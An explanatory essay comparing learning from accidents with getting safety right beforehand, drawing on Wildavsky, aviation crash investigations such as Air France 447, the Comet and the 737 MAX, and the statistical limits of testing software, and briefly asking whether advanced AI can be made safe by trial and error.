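# Learning from crashes or getting it right the first time: aviation, nuclear weapons, spaceflight and advanced AI

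## Two ways to make a dangerous technology safe

Engineers have two broad ways of making a dangerous technology safe. They can put it into use, investigate the accidents that follow and change the design so that the same accident does not happen again. Or they can try to establish, before anyone uses it, that the accident they fear will not happen. Most technologies get some of both, but a few rely mostly on one. The clearest examples are airliners, which rely mostly on the first, and nuclear weapons, which rely mostly on the second.

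In September 1994, USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737, rolled over near Pittsburgh and dived into the ground, killing all 132 people aboard. After more than four years, American investigators concluded that a valve in the rudder controls had most likely jammed and driven the rudder the opposite way from the pilots' command. The Federal Aviation Administration later ordered airlines to fit a redesigned rudder control system to their 737s. If a faulty switch set off a hydrogen bomb at an airfield outside a city, investigators might also learn something about the switch, but no government would accept such an explosion as a way to find the fault, so the bomb's designers have to find it beforehand.

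Accident-driven learning means making a technology safer by investigating its failures and changing later designs and practice. First-time-right engineering means establishing safety before first use, through analysis, generous margins, tests of parts and formal review, because a failure in use is unacceptable. Accident-driven learning can use service experience, the record of how a design has performed in real use, but most of that record is unavailable to first-time-right engineering.

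### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", a rule that nobody may try anything new until they can guarantee it will do no harm. He thought modern regulation was drifting towards trial without error and that this would make people less safe.

Wildavsky (1979) had made a shorter version of this argument nine years earlier in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that people learn from error, as scientists do when they reject hypotheses and voters do when they throw out bad governments. In his view, first models of anything are rarely reliable, so early users suffer from their faults and later users get a better machine. With fewer trials, more errors go uncorrected.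 He thought the steam engine would never have passed a test that demanded safety in advance.

Wildavsky also objected that proving no harm will occur is expensive, because somebody has to rule out an endless list of hypothetical harms. Only large organisations can afford to do this, and they crowd out small ones. A society that guards against every conceivable danger therefore ends up with one big, slow, uniform response to any danger that was not on the list. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, makes the same point in terms of knowledge. Preventing a harm in advance, which the article calls anticipation, requires knowing what the harm will be, how probable it is and which remedy works. Resilience, the capacity to recover from harm and learn from it, requires much less foresight, but it does require a stock of wealth, skill and organisation that people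 can apply to problems nobody predicted.

Wildavsky did not oppose all anticipation. In the letter he called for a balance between the two and was willing to guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils. According to the publisher's summary of the 1988 book, he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In an earlier essay, *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) were more explicit. They held that people in a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread into catastrophe would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

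Wildavsky's work contains a second exception, which does not fit neatly with the first. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a long review of the book, the sociologist James Short (1990) reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict what is coming and also know what to do about it. If either kind of knowledge is missing, he wanted more resilience. The first exception therefore depends on how much is at stake, and the second on how much people know. Both favor anticipation for a well-understood catastrophe, but they conflict when a hazard is both irreversible and poorly understood, because the stakes justify anticipation but people lack the knowledge it requires. It is hard to get clear guidance from Wildavsky for that case.

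Katzman (1988), one of the friendlier reviewers of *Searching for Safety*, ran into the same problem. He accepted most of the book and wrote that anticipation is difficult, if not impossible, with unfamiliar technologies. He suggested that a general capacity for emergency response may be the better investment for them, which is sensible as long as people survive to respond. He also acknowledged that pessimists might think it too early to judge nuclear weapons, whose long-run consequences nobody had yet seen.

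### Who has to survive

For the purpose of learning, a failure is survivable if those responsible can still investigate, correct and try again, even if people died in it. The crash of Flight 427 killed everyone aboard, but it was survivable in this sense because the manufacturer, the regulator and the airlines all survived.

Some safety engineers have objected to the thinking behind this use of "resilience". *Variability* (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2019) discusses the crash of Martinair Flight 495 at Faro in Portugal, which killed more than fifty people. The airport reopened within 24 hours and only a few flights had to divert, so by this measure the airport was resilient. The paper also describes an imaginary plant that needs one human operator. If the operator dies at work and a replacement steps in at once, the plant counts as resilient. With some burial capacity added to the system, it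 can run indefinitely despite a considerable death rate. In both examples, the result depends on whose deaths the analyst leaves out when drawing the system's boundary.

Wildavsky acknowledged that his argument relied on what he called a rule of sacrifice, that the stability of the whole depends on risk-taking by the parts. A sympathetic review, Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, said that some people come to harm while society learns about hazards. Short replied that a gain in total safety does little for those who bear the errors of others, and that companies and governments often cut corners or hide what went wrong, in which case society does not even learn from the deaths. Both objections seem right, but they concern whether it is fair to learn this way. A society can learn a great deal unfairly, so whether it can learn at all is a separate question.

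### Four conditions for learning from failure

Pesticide regulation is a useful test of learning from error because for decades it worked like an experiment, though nobody planned it as one. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States handled five risky technologies, defines learning from error as trying something, observing the outcome, and trying something new to correct any undesirable result. Morone and Woodhouse expected to find a mess, but found that trial and error had worked better than they had believed possible. They also explained why it might not work elsewhere. Their cases and the rest of this literature point to four conditions for trial and error to work.

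People can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky mocked the refusal of risk by comparing it to an old gangster film in which the boss tells Louie that his first mistake will be his last. For some technologies, that warning is accurate. Much other damage is less extreme but still partly irreversible, such as a poisoned aquifer that takes centuries to recover. The people who poisoned it can still learn from the mistake, but too late to save that aquifer.

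Failures also have to be frequent enough. The nuclear engineer Romney Duffey proposed a simple formula for how accident rates fall. In the model of Duffey (2011), the rate $\lambda$ declines with accumulated experience $\tau$ in proportion to its distance from some minimum $\lambda_m$ that never quite reaches zero:

$$\frac{d\lambda}{d\tau} = -k(\lambda - \lambda_m), \qquad \lambda(\tau) = \lambda_m + (\lambda_0 - \lambda_m)e^{-k\tau}$$

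Here $\lambda_0$ is the rate at the start and $k$ measures how fast people learn. The curve is a hypothesis, and real industries improve less smoothly. Over the whole curve, the total number of accidents above the minimum is $(\lambda_0 - \lambda_m)/k$. With made-up numbers, an industry that starts at 10 crashes per million flights above its minimum, and learns at a rate of 0.5 per million flights, has 20 crashes above the minimum as it learns. If even one crash is too many, this curve is useless unless the starting rate is already tiny, which is what first-time-right engineering aims to achieve. Duffey listed the underlying difficulty as a paradox: "Without having the events we want to avoid - we cannot learn."

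Learning from accidents gets harder as the stakes rise. *Science and Its Limits*, an essay on the regulation of hazards such as nuclear reactors, notes that large accidents are usually less probable than small ones. Operating experience therefore provides the most evidence about the least serious accidents. Small accidents can still teach people about large ones if the large ones are bigger versions of the same failures, but sometimes large accidents are a different kind of failure.

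The third condition is that investigators can find the cause in time. In the 1870s American beekeepers complained that orchard sprays were killing their bees. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed as usual and counted the dead bees. By the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers to wait until the blossom was over, and the growers did. But Morone and Woodhouse estimate that persuasive evidence of harm took about twenty-five years to accumulate for DDT, and longer for lead and asbestos. People also blamed the wrong cause, as newspapers did in 1925 when they attributed an epidemic around Philadelphia to spray residue on fruit. Ale and colleagues warn that investigators who study failed systems find broken rules, but seldom know how often people break the same rules and nothing happens. Without that comparison, the broken rule may have had nothing to do with the failure.

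Finally, the lesson has to apply to the next design. When insects grew resistant to DDT, researchers learned that frequent spraying and long-lasting chemicals speed up resistance, which is true of any insecticide. But centuries of experience with walls, moats and keeps gave fortress builders little help against aeroplanes, which could fly over these defences. Industries that depend on learning from accidents tend to keep new models close to old ones, so that the old lessons still hold.

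Even where all four conditions held fairly well, American regulators did more than learn from errors. Morone and Woodhouse found that regulators also, though unevenly, protected against the worst outcomes, erred on the side of caution, tested in advance and set priorities among hazards. Morone and Woodhouse attributed part of the good record to an ecosystem that had so far been more forgiving than anyone could reasonably expect.

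### Grades of unacceptable failure

People say "failure is not an option" about failures of very different severity. When a space probe misses its planet, the agency loses money and somebody loses years of work, and then the agency builds another probe. Losing a crew is far worse, but the agency usually survives that too. NASA lost seven astronauts with the shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and resumed shuttle flights in 1988. The four conditions can hold for both kinds of failure.

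It is harder to say whether people could learn by trial and error when an accident could destroy a city. The 1984 leak at the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal killed several thousand people, and the chemical industry carried on, so a disaster on that scale leaves many people alive to learn from it. An accidental nuclear explosion probably would too, unless another government mistook it for an attack. Trial and error is ruled out at this scale mostly because nobody would agree to it.

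With human extinction the objection is no longer about consent. There is no inquiry afterwards and no next design.

The distinction between these grades matters when judging evidence. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a robotic probe can be a reasonable risk, but it is far too high when a city is at stake. A method that has kept probe losses to a level a space agency can accept has a good record, but that record is very little evidence that the method would be safe enough to protect a city, let alone everyone.

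### Reliability, margin and redundancy

In engineering, a machine is reliable if it does its job when needed, and safe if it does no harm. Reliability and safety mostly coincide for an airliner's engines, which have to keep running, but a bomb that can never go off is safe and unreliable. The same tools can serve either one. Fault-tree analysis, which traces a failure back through the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it, is now a staple of safety work. But according to Ale and colleagues, engineers introduced it to make sure that the Minuteman nuclear missile would reach its target.

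Margin is the difference between the load a system is expected to bear and the load it can bear. If the enemy's guns can pierce ten feet of wall and the builder makes it fifteen feet thick, the margin is five feet. This is a simple and very old way of coping with ignorance, since the builder need not know exactly how powerful the guns are. But margin only helps against the kinds of danger the builder had in mind, so thicker walls gave no protection against aeroplanes that could fly over them.

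Redundancy means having a spare. If a cooling pump fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, two such pumps will fail together once in a million, provided their failures are independent. But if a single event, such as a flood or the same botched repair, disables both pumps once in every 10,000 times, the pair will fail about a hundred times as often, and a third pump in the same basement would barely help. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards that were assumed to be independent. Wildavsky, who liked redundancy, also made independence a condition, and Short thought this condition critical because failures in large, tightly connected systems tend not to be independent.

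*Your Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a series of failures at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio on 9 June 1985. Shortly after 1:35 in the morning, one of the main feedwater pumps tripped, a small malfunction that the plant should have been able to handle. Over the next twenty minutes, twelve separate equipment malfunctions occurred, several of them with a shared cause, and the operators made mistakes. The main and auxiliary steam-driven feedwater systems both went offline, and the operators could not restart them from the control room.

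### The question about AI

AI developers today mostly learn from accidents: they release a system, watch what goes wrong and fix it. People disagree about whether this can continue as the systems become more capable. Some expect a "critical try", a first use of an AI system in conditions where failure could remove humanity's ability to correct it. Losing that ability would end learning from accidents just as extinction would, even if everyone survived. Others expect failures to remain survivable and informative. Does advanced AI meet the four conditions that airliners meet? If at some point it stops meeting them, can the methods that engineers developed for nuclear weapons and spacecraft be adapted to it?

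## How airliner crashes are turned into safety improvements

Airliners meet two of the four conditions almost automatically. A crash kills a few hundred people at most, and airlines make so many flights that even rare faults eventually show up. The other two conditions, finding the cause in time and carrying the lesson to other aircraft, depend on institutions that governments had to build. The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 tested nearly every part of these institutions.

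### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic at night, killing all 228 people aboard. The crew sent no distress call.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating a crash. The country where an aircraft crashes usually leads the investigation. This one crashed in international waters, so the job fell to France, where the aircraft was registered, and to the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA. The countries that designed, built or operated an aircraft can take part too. A country that lost citizens may send an expert to visit the scene and see the facts collected so far, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. The BEA worked with representatives from Brazil, the United States,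 Britain, Germany and Senegal, who either held essential information or helped with the search. Involving other countries also makes it harder for the lead country to protect its own industry, which mattered here because both the airline and Airbus had their headquarters in France.

ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), published by the United Nations agency for civil aviation, makes preventing accidents, not assigning blame or liability, the sole objective of an investigation. Blame is excluded because a mechanic who expects the investigator to help convict him will call a lawyer before explaining what he did to the engine. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, French judges dealt with guilt separately, in a criminal case against Air France and Airbus that was still in the courts sixteen years later.

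Investigators first have to secure the evidence. On land, police fence off the site and the investigators take custody of the wreckage and the two flight recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound. The wreckage of Flight 447 lay almost four kilometres underwater. French and Brazilian ships recovered fifty bodies and some floating parts in June 2009, and for a month search teams listened for the recorders' locator beacons, whose batteries were built to last about thirty days. They heard nothing, and search teams did not bring up the recorders until May 2011.

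In the meantime, investigators had the automatic maintenance messages that the aircraft sent in its last minutes, which showed that its airspeed readings had disagreed. They suspected the pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that measure air pressure so that the computers can calculate speed. At the end of August 2009, long before anyone knew the full cause, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace most probes of the suspect type on A330s and A340s. The order was an airworthiness directive, which means that airlines may not fly an aircraft that fails to comply with it.

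The recorders showed that the pilots' response, as well as the probes, needed to improve. Ice crystals had blocked the probes for only about a minute. The autopilot had disconnected, as designed, leaving the crew with an aircraft they could still fly. The pilot at the controls then pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning that they no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recovered. New probes would make that situation rarer, but they wouldn't help pilots handle it.

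BEA published its final report on Air France Flight 447 in July 2012. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash*, the report contained 25 recommendations, including better training for pilots, instructors and inspectors, and its criticism of the safety authorities went further than expected. BEA also asked for changes to flight recorders, search and rescue, and the transmission of flight data. EASA updated its technical standards for pitot tubes, began writing new certification rules for icing and started work on how crews deal with automation. ICAO later required locator beacons that last ninety days.

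Governments must respond to safety recommendations but can decline to follow them. Under Annex 13, a government that receives a recommendation has ninety days to reply with what it has done, what it is considering or why it will do nothing.

### Where the chain breaks

Flight 447 crashed partly because earlier incidents had not led to a fix in time. Pitot probes had iced up on previous flights, and the crews had landed safely. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, EASA studied those events before the crash and confirmed that the failure was severe, but decided not to make new probes mandatory. Replacement of the probes began anyway on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident.

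Many investigations never produce a proper report. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), found that governments had completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023. The rate was 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and 19% in Africa. Some reports stay secret, and others lack clear recommendations.

The most frustrating failures happen when a good report's recommendations are not carried out. On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents. Its report *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to weaknesses in airspace design, oversight and risk management at the Federal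 Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Army. Many of those weaknesses were old. For example, aircraft in busy airspace must broadcast their position through ADS-B Out, but the rules do not require ADS-B In, which receives these signals and shows pilots the traffic around them. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, counted 17 recommendations since 2006 to require ADS-B In, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026).

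Homendy (2026), in *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*, told senators that ADS-B In would have warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision, instead of the 19.5 seconds they had. She also said that after a collision in Indiana killed 83 people in 1969, the board asked the FAA to require a collision avoidance system in all civil aircraft. Airliners got one only two decades later, after Congress had required it. Of the 25 recommendations that followed the crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 near Buffalo in 2009, she said, the board closed ten after judging the FAA's response unacceptable.

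Homendy advocates for her board's recommendations, and the board does not have to weigh costs as the FAA does. An agency that accepted every recommendation would sometimes spend money that could have saved more lives elsewhere, so a refusal does not prove that it made a mistake. But the FAA's position on ADS-B In looks weak. American Airlines has already fitted it to more than 300 of its aircraft, and Homendy said that a receiver for a small plane costs a few hundred dollars. The Air Current, an aviation news site, called the FAA's formal 2026 reply to the board's latest request "especially vague".

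The FAA did take steps to keep helicopters and airliners apart around the airport, and it barred controllers from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid each other, as KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports. After twenty years, 67 deaths and pressure from the victims' families, congressional negotiators agreed in November 2026 to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft, but they had not settled the rules for military ones.

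### The Comet

Investigators sometimes have to advise whether a type of aircraft may keep flying before they know why one crashed. The British got this wrong in 1954 with the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers.

The Comet cruised about twice as high as most propeller airliners. The air there is too thin to breathe, so the cabin had to hold a much higher pressure than the air outside. The cabin swelled slightly on every climb and shrank back on every descent. Metal that can bear a heavy load once may crack after bearing a lighter one thousands of times, a process engineers call fatigue.

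De Havilland's tests looked reassuring. British rules required a cabin to withstand twice its working pressure. The company designed for two and a half times, and a test section of the forward fuselage withstood twice the working pressure. Before the Comet entered service in 1952, the company also put that section through about 2,000 cycles at slightly more than working pressure. It resumed the cycling in 1953, and the section lasted until about 18,000 cycles, when a crack started at the corner of a window.

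On 10 January 1954 a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline, BOAC, voluntarily grounded its Comets. While most of the wreckage was still on the seabed, a committee listed possible causes, with fire among the most likely, and the manufacturer, de Havilland, made dozens of modifications to address them. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples after only about 900 pressurised flights, killing 21 people.

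The government then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. The Royal Navy raised most of the Elba wreck, and engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough built a tank around the fuselage of another Comet, filled both with water, and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure while hydraulic jacks flexed the wings. They used water instead of air because it hardly compresses, so the cabin would split without exploding and destroying the evidence. This aircraft had already made about 1,230 pressurised flights, and it failed after the equivalent of about 1,830 more. The total of about 3,060 was a sixth of what the test section had survived. The engineers later found signs of fatigue in the Elba wreckage too, at the corner of an opening in the cabin roof.

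The section de Havilland used to measure fatigue had lasted so long because the company had earlier used the same section for a strength test at twice the working pressure. That load permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, where stress concentrates. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed the stretched spots. Each later cycle had to overcome that squeeze before it could pull a crack open, so cracks took far longer to start. Comets in airline service had not been through such a severe test, so their window corners had much less of this protection.

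Even a clean test specimen could have misled de Havilland. Three Comets of the same design failed at about 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights, so an engineer who tested only the last would have thought the other two safe. The large safety margin did not help either, because it applied to bursting under a single load. Nobody at the company was careless by the standards of the day, as they had tested with a wide margin against the danger they understood best.

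Later Comets had thicker skins and redesigned windows. Manufacturers also learned to run fatigue tests on a complete airframe that had not already been overloaded. The British inquiry was held in public, so Boeing and Douglas could use its findings on their own first jet airliners.

### Learning without a crash

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn pilots at every other airline. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and their plane hit the ridge, killing all 92 people aboard.

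Since 1976, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have been able to send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because pilots would be reluctant to confess to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA removes names before sharing a report. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that are reported promptly, but not for crimes or accidents. The system has received well over a million reports. They can reveal that a hazard exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because people choose what to report.

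Routine flight-data analysis fills that gap. Airlines copy data from ordinary flights, and software flags events such as a landing approach that is too fast or too steep. If 2% of approaches to one runway are unstable and the usual figure is 0.5%, the airline can investigate before an aircraft overruns the runway. Because the data include uneventful flights, analysts can see how often crews break a rule and nothing happens, a comparison that Ale and colleagues complained accident investigators usually lack. These programmes rely on agreements that managers will not use the data to punish individual pilots.

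The last step was to decide jointly what to fix. In the late 1990s American airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. It studied groups of similar accidents, ranked possible remedies by how many deaths each might prevent, and got its members to adopt the best ones, often without waiting for a regulation. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) describes how the team assigns each fatal accident to one principal category, which lets it focus on the worst categories and check afterwards whether the remedies worked.

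Duffey's paradox, that people cannot learn without the events they want to avoid, is therefore only partly true of aviation. Most serious accidents have similar events that do no harm, and airlines can study those. This works only if the harmless events are enough like the fatal ones and somebody acts on them, which did not happen with the iced probes.

### How far the risk has fallen

The longest consistent series comes from Arnold Barnett of MIT, who asks what chance a passenger has of dying on boarding a flight. In the figures he calculated with Jan Reig Torra, which MIT News' *Study* reports, the worldwide risk fell by a factor of 39 in half a century:

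| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The other long series measure slightly different things, but they also show fatal accident rates falling. IATA counts one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Boeing, which counts only large jets and excludes those built in China and the former Soviet Union, finds that the fatal accident rate was 60% lower in the last decade than in the one before.

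A single year's figures depend heavily on definitions. For 2025, IATA lists eight fatal accidents with 394 deaths on board. ICAO, which counts only scheduled flights, lists four with 387 deaths, and puts the fatal accident rate at 0.11 per million departures, down from 0.27 in 2024. Boeing lists three. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that one crash accounts for two-thirds of the deaths in ICAO's total. On 12 June, an Air India Boeing 787 lost power after take-off from Ahmedabad and crashed, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. Boeing leaves this crash out because its cause was still officially categorised as "unknown" when the company published. Including it would raise Boeing's ten-year count of fatal accidents only from 31 to 32, but would increase the 1,115 deaths on board by more than a fifth.

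Worldwide totals for 2026 will not exist until the year is over, but its fatal airline accidents include one at New York's LaGuardia airport on 22 March, when a landing Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck and both pilots died (*The 7 Deadliest US Aviation Accidents of 2026 So Far*, 2026).

### How much credit investigation deserves

Barnett attributes the improvement to technology such as collision avoidance systems, to extensive training and to the work of bodies like the FAA and the NTSB. He does not estimate how much each contributed, which seems hard to do because they depend on one another. For decades, the deadliest type of accident was a crew flying a sound aircraft into a mountain or the sea. After TWA 514, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns of approaching ground, and after more crashes of the same kind it required a better one with a built-in map of the terrain.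 Boeing's figures for 2016–2025 include just one fatal accident of this type. Investigation and avionics both deserve credit for the decline, because investigators showed what was killing people and engineers built the remedy.

Other improvements depended less on crashes. Jet engines were much more reliable than the big piston engines they replaced, and manufacturers improved them further with test stands and routine maintenance data. Satellite navigation and better weather forecasts would have come without accident reports.

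Boeing's table of accidents by aircraft type shows that the first generation of the 737 had 0.87 fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft per million departures, compared with 0.27 for the second and 0.08 for the third. Each generation built on the one before, so the decline fits the idea that design stability lets old lessons accumulate. But the figures don't isolate the effect of design, because each generation also flew in a later period, with better training and air traffic control, and old aircraft tend to end up with poorer airlines.

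Differences between countries suggest that aircraft alone cannot explain the trend. In the countries with the worst safety records, a passenger's risk in 2018–2022 was 36.5 times that in the safest group, although airlines everywhere buy mostly the same few families of aircraft and can read the same published reports. The difference must come largely from training, maintenance, airports and supervision. Countries that finish more of their accident reports are not necessarily safer. The former Soviet republics complete the largest share of theirs, yet their five-year accident rate is 2.26 per million flights, against 0.18 in North Asia, where governments complete fewer. This is weak evidence against investigation, since a report from one country can protect passengers in another, but it does suggest that lessons only help where somebody has the money and authority to apply them. ICAO's audits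 found that resolving known safety problems was among the weakest areas of national oversight worldwide.

The US airline safety record is the best evidence that aviation can learn without crashes. In the late 1990s the FAA set out to cut the fatality rate on scheduled passenger flights by 80% by 2007. Barnett (2019) found that the risk of death per flight on US airlines fell by 95%, from 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–96 to 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–15. Fatal crashes had become too rare to teach many new lessons, so much of the improvement probably came from applying old lessons and studying flights on which nobody died.

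### The 737 MAX

The fourth generation of the 737, the MAX, interrupted this progress. Boeing gave it larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. The company wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessor, partly so that airlines would not have to retrain pilots in a simulator. It therefore added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

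Boeing accepted this because it assumed that if MCAS misfired, pilots would recognise the problem as a familiar fault, a runaway tail motor, and correct it within about four seconds. The assumption became more important during development, when Boeing increased the furthest MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some of the FAA staff reviewing the aircraft did not know of the change. Boeing had not properly considered that a failed sensor would also cause a stall warning and contradictory speed and altitude readings while the nose was dropping. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

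The first warning came on 28 October 2018, when MCAS activated wrongly on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot happened to be riding in the cockpit, the crew switched off the tail motor, and they landed safely. They left the most important facts out of the maintenance log, including how they had regained control. The next morning the same aircraft, with a different crew, crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

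This time the investigators found the mechanism quickly. Within ten days of the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots to handle the fault with the existing procedure for a runaway tail motor. In December, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA judged that the directive would keep the risk acceptable while Boeing rewrote the software, and it let the aircraft keep flying.

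On 10 March 2019, MCAS misfired on an Ethiopian Airlines flight leaving Addis Ababa. The crew did switch off the tail motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. The two crashes killed 346 people in total.

The second Comet crashed because nobody yet knew what had destroyed the first. Boeing and the FAA did know what had caused the first MAX crash before the second one happened. A directive can reach every aircraft of a type within days, and their interim directive did, but it failed to prevent the second crash because it still assumed that pilots would identify the fault and deal with it in time, as the pilots in the first crash had not.

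Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, the FAA among the last, and American authorities kept it grounded for twenty months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once per event and can never overpower the pilots. The FAA also required the simulator training that Boeing had hoped to avoid. By the end of 2025 the MAX had had no more fatal crashes. Boeing puts its lifetime rate at 0.27 fatal losses per million departures, the same as the second-generation 737, and both losses came before the fix. But two losses at that rate imply only about seven million flights in total, and an aircraft twice as dangerous as the third-generation 737 would still have about a one-in-three chance of completing that many without a fatal loss.

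## Why testing cannot prove that a failure is one in a billion

An airliner has no service record when it first carries passengers, so its maker has to satisfy the regulator with other evidence. For a system whose failure could destroy the aircraft, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the software reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that even at that rate, the system would have about a one-in-ten chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years. Each aircraft has many such systems, so a much looser requirement would be hard to defend.

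### How long a test would have to last

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ failures per hour. Its chance of running for $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$. If engineers run it for $T$ hours and nothing goes wrong, they still don't know the rate, but high rates become hard to believe. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would have given such a clean test only a 5% chance:

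$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

If a system runs for T hours without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/T failures per hour. A thousand hours without a failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate worse than about one failure in 333 hours. Ruling out anything worse than one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing, which is 342,000 years for one unit or 342 years for a thousand units running day and night. These figures assume that nothing fails during the test. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and if the engineers fix the fault, they have changed the design and, strictly speaking, should restart the test.

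The formula suits software fairly well, though not parts that weaken with use, as the Comet's cabin did. Software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the first day, and each causes a failure only when particular inputs arrive, which happens more or less at random. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers would wait, on average, to see a single failure if the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight were one in a billion. They would wait 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten.

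The wait is much shorter for a system that acts rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 1.3 years, but flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. Computers have become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very long simulated tests had become feasible. They added that the main doubts were now about whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers make mistakes.

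### What a clean record predicts

In their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a program is likely to keep working if it has already run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For an observer who knew nothing about the program beforehand, they derived this answer:

$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 10,000 hours is 9%, and its chance of lasting another 999,000 is 0.1%. A failure-free run therefore supports some confidence over a future period of about the same length, and very little beyond that.

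An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can claim more, but most of the confidence comes from that earlier belief. Somebody who wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

That belief might rest on the developers' record. Suppose their method has produced a good enough program in all ten of their past projects. By similar reasoning, an observer who started from ignorance should give the eleventh project an 11 in 12 chance of success, which does little to support a one-in-a-billion claim. This estimate also assumes that the eleventh project resembles the others, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A good record and a clean test together justify more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood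 and Strigini did not think the improvement would be dramatic.

Removing bugs as testing finds them would also take too long. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from a program one at a time. With one bug removed, the program failed on 98% of inputs, and with six removed, on fewer than 0.1%. If the failure rate kept falling along the same curve, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing, because by then the program would almost never fail. For the experiment's other five programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Real software also has bugs that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in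 roughly 5,000 years of running. Fixing a bug can also introduce new ones.

Engineers can compensate for some of what they don't know about a beam or a pressure cabin by building it stronger than their calculations require. Software has no obvious equivalent, because it usually fails on an odd combination of events rather than under too heavy a load. A program that handles the inputs 1,000 and 1,002 correctly may still crash on 1,001.

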